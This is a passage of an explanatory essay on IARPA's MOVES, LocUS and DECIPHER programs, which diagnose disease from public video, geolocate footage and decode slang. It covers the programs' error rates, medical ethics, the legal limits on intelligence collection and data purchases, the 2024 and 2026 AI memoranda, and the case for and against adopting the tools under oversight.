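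Even doctors with all of this information can be wrong for years. Emory University slides from 2019 describe a 71-year-old man whose diagnosis had been Parkinson's disease for ten years. Six months later, his doctors changed it to progressive supranuclear palsy, which can look much the same. MOVES's testers will therefore need patients with well-established diagnoses. This is easiest for Huntington's disease, which has a genetic test.

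### Searching a crowd for Parkinson's disease

*Prevalence of Parkinson's disease across North America* (Marras et al., 2018) estimates that 572 of every 100,000 people aged 45 or older have the disease. Suppose software correctly classifies 95% of people with Parkinson's and 95% of people without it, a higher accuracy than most in the 2025 review. Among 100,000 people in that age group, it would find 543 of the 572 who have the disease and wrongly flag 4,971 others, so only about one in ten of the people it flagged would have Parkinson's.

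Parkinson's is far more common among a specialist clinic's patients than among the public, so a good result in a clinic would be weak evidence that the software would work on public video.

A positive result is somewhat more likely to be correct for the man in the lobby, because Parkinson's becomes more common with age. If 2% of men his age have it, a positive result from the same software would raise the chance that he has it to about 28%. More clips of him would not necessarily make the result more reliable, because if a shoulder injury stops his arm from swinging, the software will make the same mistake every time.

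### Telemedicine and open-source video

IARPA describes MOVES mainly as an aid to telemedicine, and better remote diagnosis would help many patients. People with cervical dystonia, which twists the neck, wait almost seven years on average for a diagnosis, according to Cif and colleagues' September paper. In *Could computer vision help spot dementia early?*, Weiler (2026) describes a similar problem with dementia, which may go unnoticed until someone gets lost or has a bad fall. Weiler interviews Ehsan Adeli, a psychiatry professor at Stanford, about how video and other sensors could help clinicians notice such disorders sooner.

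But the difficulties IARPA emphasizes don't fit a video appointment well, because a doctor can ask the patient to take off a coat, move the camera and walk across the room. The clothing The Sociable describes includes tunics, headwear and camouflage as well as winter jackets. Software that can handle these would be useful for some medical videos, such as a relative's recording of a symptom that comes and goes, but far more useful for video of people who can't or won't cooperate.

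IARPA is open about this second use. It describes MOVES as a test of a long-term goal of developing tools that can assess the health of "individuals and populations from open-source data". Open-source here means publicly available, such as news footage or social media videos. The draft also mentions helping medical professionals use open-source video for diagnosis. IARPA's launch notice lists such videos among the sources from which the five programs would extract intelligence. ExecutiveGov also expects uses in healthcare and intelligence.

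Telemedicine is therefore a real use of MOVES, but the program's long-term goal, not telemedicine, explains why an intelligence agency would pay for it.

Assessing a population might seem safer than assessing a person, because some errors cancel out. If an agency knows how often its software is wrong, it can correct the total:

Estimated share with the disease = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

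In the Parkinson's example, the software flags 5.51% of people, and the formula gives the right answer, 0.57%. But if the false-alarm rate in a new country is 6% because people there wear looser clothes, and the agency still assumes 5%, the formula would give about 1.7%, almost three times the true figure. People with severe symptoms may also appear in fewer public videos, which would lower the estimate by an unknown amount.

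### Judging leaders' health from a distance

Governments have long tried to assess foreign leaders without being able to examine them. In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, had the psychoanalyst Walter Langer write a profile of Adolf Hitler. The CIA later set up a unit for such work under the psychiatrist Jerrold Post. President Jimmy Carter read its profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat before the Camp David peace talks of 1978.

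A leader's physical health can matter just as much. French doctors diagnosed the Shah of Iran with lymphoma in 1974, and he kept it secret. The US government apparently did not learn how ill he was until 1979, after he had lost power. If it had known earlier, it might have judged his hold on the country differently, though it misjudged many other things too.

Analysts have already tried to diagnose a leader from the way he moves. A 2008 study for a Pentagon research office, which USA Today published in 2015, used video of Vladimir Putin. The study concluded that he had a neurological abnormality, which it identified as Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism, but acknowledged that nobody could confirm this without a brain scan.

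*"Gunslinger's gait"*, a 2015 paper in The BMJ by the neurologists Araújo, Ferreira and colleagues, reached a very different conclusion from similar material. They noticed on video that Putin's right arm swung less than his left, a common early sign of Parkinson's disease, and then found the same pattern in other senior Russian officials. They also found a KGB manual that taught agents to keep the right hand near a weapon as they walked, and suggested training as the most likely explanation. They could not examine Putin either, so their explanation is also unproven. But MOVES's software could easily report the arm swing as a sign of disease, and it would have no information about the manual.

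When rumors about Putin's health spread again in 2022, then-CIA director William Burns said publicly that Putin seemed "entirely too healthy". Burns did not explain how the agency had reached that view.

### Diagnosis without examination or consent

Medical ethics has a rule against diagnosing strangers. In 1964 an American magazine asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate, was mentally fit for office, and many gave damning answers without having met him. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted a rule, now called the Goldwater rule, that forbids psychiatrists to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have consent. In 2017 the American Medical Association told all physicians not to diagnose people in the media without a personal examination.

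Both rules are mainly about public statements, so they don't clearly cover a doctor who gives an agency a confidential opinion. But the reasons behind them still apply, because the doctor may be wrong and the person has not agreed. If the opinion stays secret, nobody's reputation suffers, but mistakes are harder to correct. The man in the lobby couldn't ask for a second opinion, as a patient can, because he would never know that anyone had diagnosed him.

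In a video appointment, a diagnosis is meant to help the patient. An intelligence agency might use one to predict when a leader will leave office, or to pressure an official who wants to hide an illness. It might also learn that a stranger has a treatable disease and not tell them. Cif and colleagues obtained consent from every patient or legal guardian in their studies, which a program based on public video could not do for the people it assesses. The Sociable suggests also using a known condition to confirm someone's identity, but IARPA hasn't listed this as a purpose.

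The best defense of MOVES is that agencies already make these judgments with worse tools. An analyst who thinks a president looks frail may rely on a general impression from a few seconds of television. Software could instead measure the president's walking speed in 200 videos taken over five years and show that it had not changed. That could stop a false rumor from reaching people who decide on war or sanctions. Leaders also have a weaker claim to privacy about illnesses that affect how they govern.

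This is a good defense of measuring the movements of a small number of leaders, if the software improves on an expert's judgment. IARPA could test this by giving neurologists the same clips with and without the software. If the animations made them more confident but no more accurate, MOVES would make the existing problem worse. Privacy law may also limit whom an agency can assess, but it would not determine whether a diagnosis was sound.

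The defense doesn't work for ordinary people, because no analyst now watches thousands of strangers' videos for signs of Parkinson's disease. Software that did this would make medical judgments that nobody makes today, rather than replace a worse method. At the error rates in the Parkinson's example, about nine in ten of the people it flagged would not have the disease.

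## The rules that limit how the tools may be used

Different rules apply to funding research, collecting data and using a finished tool on people. For example, IARPA could properly pay a team to test LocUS on videos of volunteers, but an agency could later break the rules by using the same software to follow an American journalist.

| Act | Example | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Funding research | IARPA pays a team to film patients for MOVES | Research-subject protections and IARPA's own terms |
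| Collecting data | An agency buys a million social media videos | The Fourth Amendment, surveillance laws, Executive Order 12333 and the commercial-data policy |
| Using a tool | An analyst runs LocUS on one of the videos | Executive Order 12333, the June 2026 AI memorandum and the agency's procedures |

### Consent and privacy plans in research

Executive Order 12333, the presidential order on intelligence, requires agencies that sponsor research on people to follow the federal health department's guidelines. A review board usually weighs the risks, and participants give informed consent. A MOVES team that wanted to film people with Parkinson's disease would normally need both the review and the consent.

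These protections don't cover many of the people the tools could affect. The federal rules exempt much research on publicly available information, so a team might be able to train software on news footage without asking the people in it. The rules also don't count authorized intelligence operations as research, so the consent requirements would no longer apply once an agency used the finished software on a real case.

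IARPA has added its own privacy requirements in the past. HIATUS, its program for working out who wrote a text, is a useful comparison because Perry Sherouse has managed it along with DECIPHER and LocUS, according to The Sociable. IARPA's *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022) required every bidder to submit a privacy plan explaining how it would protect personal information while collecting, sending, processing and storing it. Teams had to update the plan at the start of each phase and whenever they proposed new data. They also had to provide evidence for any claim that data were anonymous and get IARPA's approval for any dataset from outside the program.

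HIATUS had good reason to ask for that evidence. Its testers planned to hire writers and mix their work into dozens of collections of online text, such as posts from a hobby forum. They would remove personal details from the posts, but the program was based on the premise that writing style alone can identify an author. HIATUS also funded software that rewrites a text to hide who wrote it. The public descriptions of the five new programs include no similar tool for people who don't want an agency to locate or diagnose them.

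It is unclear whether the 2026 call requires a privacy plan. The call's data management plan doesn't rule one out, because HIATUS required both. The call may ask for a privacy plan elsewhere, or IARPA may negotiate one into each agreement. A good privacy plan would cover bystanders' faces and voices in LocUS's videos, and whether someone could recognize a MOVES patient from the animated skeleton alone.

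Even a strict plan would cover only the research. The HIATUS plan covered data teams used to build and test their software, not messages an agency might analyze with it years later.

### Collecting data about Americans and foreigners

Executive Order 12333 lets agencies collect, keep and share information about "US persons" only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and most US organizations. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the United States in order to learn about US persons' domestic activities. But the procedures can allow agencies to collect publicly available information, which would include many videos on social media.

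The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, also limits the government when it demands records from a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of a phone's location history. The Court applied the same reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026, because even a brief record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Agencies argue that *Carpenter* covers only records they force a company to hand over, not data they buy, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026).

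US government agencies buy a lot of data. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. An airline-owned data broker sold the government more than five billion ticket records, according to Biometric Update's *Congress moves to tighten oversight of commercial data in intelligence operations*.

The intelligence community has had a policy on such purchases since 2024. Agencies must consider extra protections for "sensitive" datasets, such as limiting access, requiring written approval or deleting information about US persons. A dataset counts as sensitive if it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a minimal amount of data on activity that shows someone's "pattern of life" over a long period. Just Security objects that each agency decides what these terms mean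 and which protections to use. The policy doesn't automatically treat location data as sensitive, even though the government would need a warrant to demand some of the same data from a phone company.

Congress has tried to set firmer limits, with little success. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take it up. A later bill, H.R. 7901, has sections on warrants for location information, limits on how long agencies can keep data, and a ban on intelligence agencies acquiring US persons' data.

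The latest intelligence authorization act known to be law is part of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The House had wanted to require agencies to purge information about US persons that they gathered incidentally from commercial and public sources. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the final act left out the House's major changes to open-source intelligence, so that requirement probably did not survive.

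Foreigners abroad have much weaker protection. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* points out that the United States has accepted no binding, enforceable international commitment to limit mass surveillance with AI. President Biden's order on safeguards for signals intelligence still stands, but it applies to material such as intercepted messages and would probably not cover a video anyone can watch online.

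### What replaced the October 2024 AI rules

In October 2024, Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), along with a framework for using AI in national security. The framework banned some uses, listed high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. Two bans are relevant to the five programs. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's disability from biometric data alone.

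On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced the earlier memorandum and its "associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Under the new memorandum, agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Their use of AI must respect the Constitution and privacy law, and agency leaders are accountable for this. The memorandum doesn't list prohibited or high-impact uses, and it gives nobody a right to sue.

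It left the details to a governance policy and a classified annex, both due by 3 September. No public version of the policy is known. The White House wanted the policy to follow the civilian government's AI rules where appropriate. Those rules require testing and impact assessments for high-impact uses. The intelligence agencies may therefore already have detailed limits that the public can't see.

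The administration and its critics disagree about how much has changed. The White House called the Biden memorandum outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" (*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect rights (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). But Klare sees it as part of a more cautious approach than the administration's earlier one (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026).

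These views are compatible. The new memorandum calls for reliable, controllable systems and standard methods for testing them, which is more cautious than just removing rules. But a reliable tool can still be used harmfully. The 2024 framework also had weaknesses, since it relied almost entirely on agencies to police themselves.

EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when many noncitizens have the same legal protection. The wording could mislead an analyst who reads only the memorandum, but it doesn't remove the protection that Executive Order 12333 gives to permanent residents.

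Congress may add more rules in the authorization act for fiscal year 2027. Under the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the director of national intelligence would have to tell the intelligence committees about any novel use of AI before an agency deployed it, and issue guidance on AI agents. IARPA would have to study how the agencies' use of AI could accidentally escalate a conflict. The House committee's version would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community by law. Neither version was law when the committees approved them, and the provisions could still change considerably, as the House found with last year's act.

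A company that supplies an AI model may also try to limit its use. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to exclude it from defense contracts, and Anthropic sued. The Spokesman-Review cites a New York Times report that Anthropic had agreed to analysis of some classified surveillance data but not of bulk commercial data on Americans.

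Teams that build on commercial models could face the same dispute. But a company's terms are a poor substitute for law, because an agency can choose another supplier, and the June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off an AI system they depend on.

### Locating a hostage and locating a protester

Executive Order 12333 explicitly allows agencies to collect information needed to protect people, including hostages of international terrorist groups. If kidnappers abroad posted a video of an American aid worker, running LocUS on it would fit that purpose and the program's stated uses.

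Acting on the result is subject to separate rules. If the hostage were in Ohio, the FBI or local police would normally lead the search and would usually need a warrant to enter a home, except in an emergency. Even an estimate that met LocUS's accuracy target would be weak grounds for searching any one home.

If an American posts a video of a peaceful protest in Chicago, with no sign of a crime or a foreign connection, an intelligence agency would have no proper reason to locate the protester. The 2024 framework would have specifically prohibited tracking someone just for protesting. The current public rules lead to the same result, but only through the general ban on unauthorized surveillance and the older limits on domestic intelligence.

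A foreign connection could change the answer. Trump's 2025 memorandum on domestic terrorism, NSPM-7, calls for investigating some US organizations and their funders for possible foreign ties. The administration has also designated foreign groups, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe, as terrorist organizations. Just Security argues that this could let agencies use foreign intelligence powers against US organizations with only a distant link to those groups. If the protester's group had once held a joint event with one of the designated groups, an agency might claim a valid purpose.

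One video reveals one place, but 200 videos from the same account could reveal where the protester lives, worships and sees a doctor. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned similar information, but they may not apply if the agency works out the locations from public posts rather than demanding records.

The commercial-data policy could miss the problem too. If an agency buys the videos without their metadata, the dataset contains no coordinates and may not seem sensitive, but LocUS could then turn it into a location history. Agencies should therefore judge a dataset by what their tools can extract from it, not just by what it contains when they buy it.

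### Slang in messages and illness on video

Foreign intelligence programs collect some Americans' messages without a warrant, for example when an American writes to a foreigner under surveillance. Suppose an agency has lawfully collected such a conversation between cousins, and the American uses a slang term the analyst doesn't understand. If the analyst is allowed to read the message, looking up the term with DECIPHER intrudes little further on the American's privacy.

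The glossary entry needs more care, because quoting the American's message could spread private information to people who have no reason to see it. Agencies generally hide US persons' names in intelligence reports and have procedures for "unmasking" requests, in which another official asks for the name. The Senate's bill would write those procedures into law. But hiding a name may not be enough. Just Security cites studies in which AI agents matched anonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified people in redacted interviews. If only five people use a term, an entry that names their group almost identifies them.

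Searching all the messages for unfamiliar slang would be a bigger step. According to IARPA's draft, DECIPHER would let agencies "scour large, diverse collections" for relevant communications, so it would help determine which conversations an analyst reads. That could bring many more Americans' messages to an analyst's attention. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models weaken the rules meant to protect Americans in this kind of data. The Brennan Center adds that AI can mistake satire or humor for a real threat, which is a particular danger with slang.

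The rules place few limits on an agency that wants to use video footage to assess whether a foreign president has Parkinson's disease. The president's health is a normal subject of foreign intelligence, the footage is public, and a foreign leader doesn't have the protections given to US persons. The main limits are the agency's own standards for analysis, including standards for how clearly it reports uncertainty.

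For a US senator, the same assessment would usually be improper because it would serve no foreign intelligence purpose. An agency investigating whether a foreign government was blackmailing the senator might have a counterintelligence reason, but it would still have to explain why it needed a diagnosis. The main federal health-privacy law would give the senator little protection because it mostly covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, not an agency watching the senator on television.

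The 2024 ban on inferring disability might have covered both politicians if the software relied only on the way they walked. No published rule has replaced it. The loss of the old framework therefore matters most for MOVES, although it is unclear how agencies would have applied the ban to a neurological illness.

### The critics' case and the defense

The Sociable and several civil-liberties groups argue that agencies should not adopt the tools without firm limits. Between them, they give three reasons: the tools work on anyone's data, agencies tend to find new purposes for the tools they have, and secrecy makes abuse hard to correct. *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI* (Richman, 2026) reports that Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation made a similar demand about all government AI in testimony to Congress.

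The tools work on anyone's data. LocUS, for example, can't distinguish a hostage video from a holiday video. The Sociable speculates that agencies could buy videos through the Intelligence Community Data Consortium, ODNI's planned marketplace for commercial and public data, and then use LocUS to locate them all. If LocUS succeeded, neither step would require a new kind of technology.

Defenders reply that being able to do something is different from being allowed to do it. The Pentagon's chief technology officer maintains that law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. Government task forces have also warned for decades that the agencies would fall behind if they ignored open sources, so a complete ban on using public data would harm their work.

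The reply works for clear cases such as the protester in Chicago, but it depends on what counts as surveillance, and the Pentagon doesn't count large purchases of commercial data. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over this point, argued in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) that some AI surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. The examples of purchased location data support his view.

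Some strong historical evidence supports the claim that purposes widen. During the Vietnam War, an Army intelligence program used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and antiwar groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. After the September 2001 attacks, the government used a law on business records to collect Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense*.

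The Sociable's *US spy tech agency IARPA ‘DECIPHER’ program* (2026) offers weaker evidence. It warns that DECIPHER could spread from text messages to social media and domestic use, and quotes ODNI's Aaron Lukas on "breaking all sorts of laws" as a CIA officer. Lukas was describing recruiting sources, mostly overseas, and spying usually breaks the laws of the country where it happens, so the remark is weak evidence that he would ignore US law.

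IARPA can cite its announced uses, such as hostage recovery, and LocUS's exclusion of face and voice recognition. Congress also restricted the bulk collection of phone records and later ended the program. The Senate's 2027 bill would go further by limiting the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence and barring the Homeland Security Department's intelligence office from collecting information on US persons.

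But a stated use doesn't bind the agency that later receives the tool, and LocUS's draft already included finding "malign actors" on social media. In its report, the Senate committee also encourages agencies to consider voice-based tools for assessing the risk that employees, contractors and others pose. This shows how readily officials look for new uses of software that assesses people, though it isn't an abuse. The correction of the phone-records program isn't very reassuring either, since the public debate began only after Edward Snowden leaked the program's existence.

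Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which focuses on Britain, finds that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret. Under such secrecy, a person whom LocUS wrongly placed near a crime would probably never find out, and so could not correct the mistake.

The defense is that overseers can see what the public can't. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee (2026), argued that the committee has a "heightened responsibility" to check intelligence work because that work is hidden. Inspectors general can investigate complaints, courts supervise some surveillance, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs.

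These bodies have real powers but also obvious gaps. The oversight board lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members. According to the House bill, some intelligence spending is missing from the budget documents agencies send to Congress, and only one part of the intelligence community has ever had a clean financial audit. Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's inspector general, told Congress that a lack of law enforcement powers had inhibited oversight. He was asking for more power for his own office, and Federal News Network reports that the House bill would grant it.

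The critics' argument is a good reason to set limits before an agency adopts one of these tools, but not to stop the research. An agency could require a written purpose for every LocUS search, keep a log that analysts can't edit, and let its inspector general check a random sample. Each year, it could also publish the number of searches involving US persons without revealing any target.
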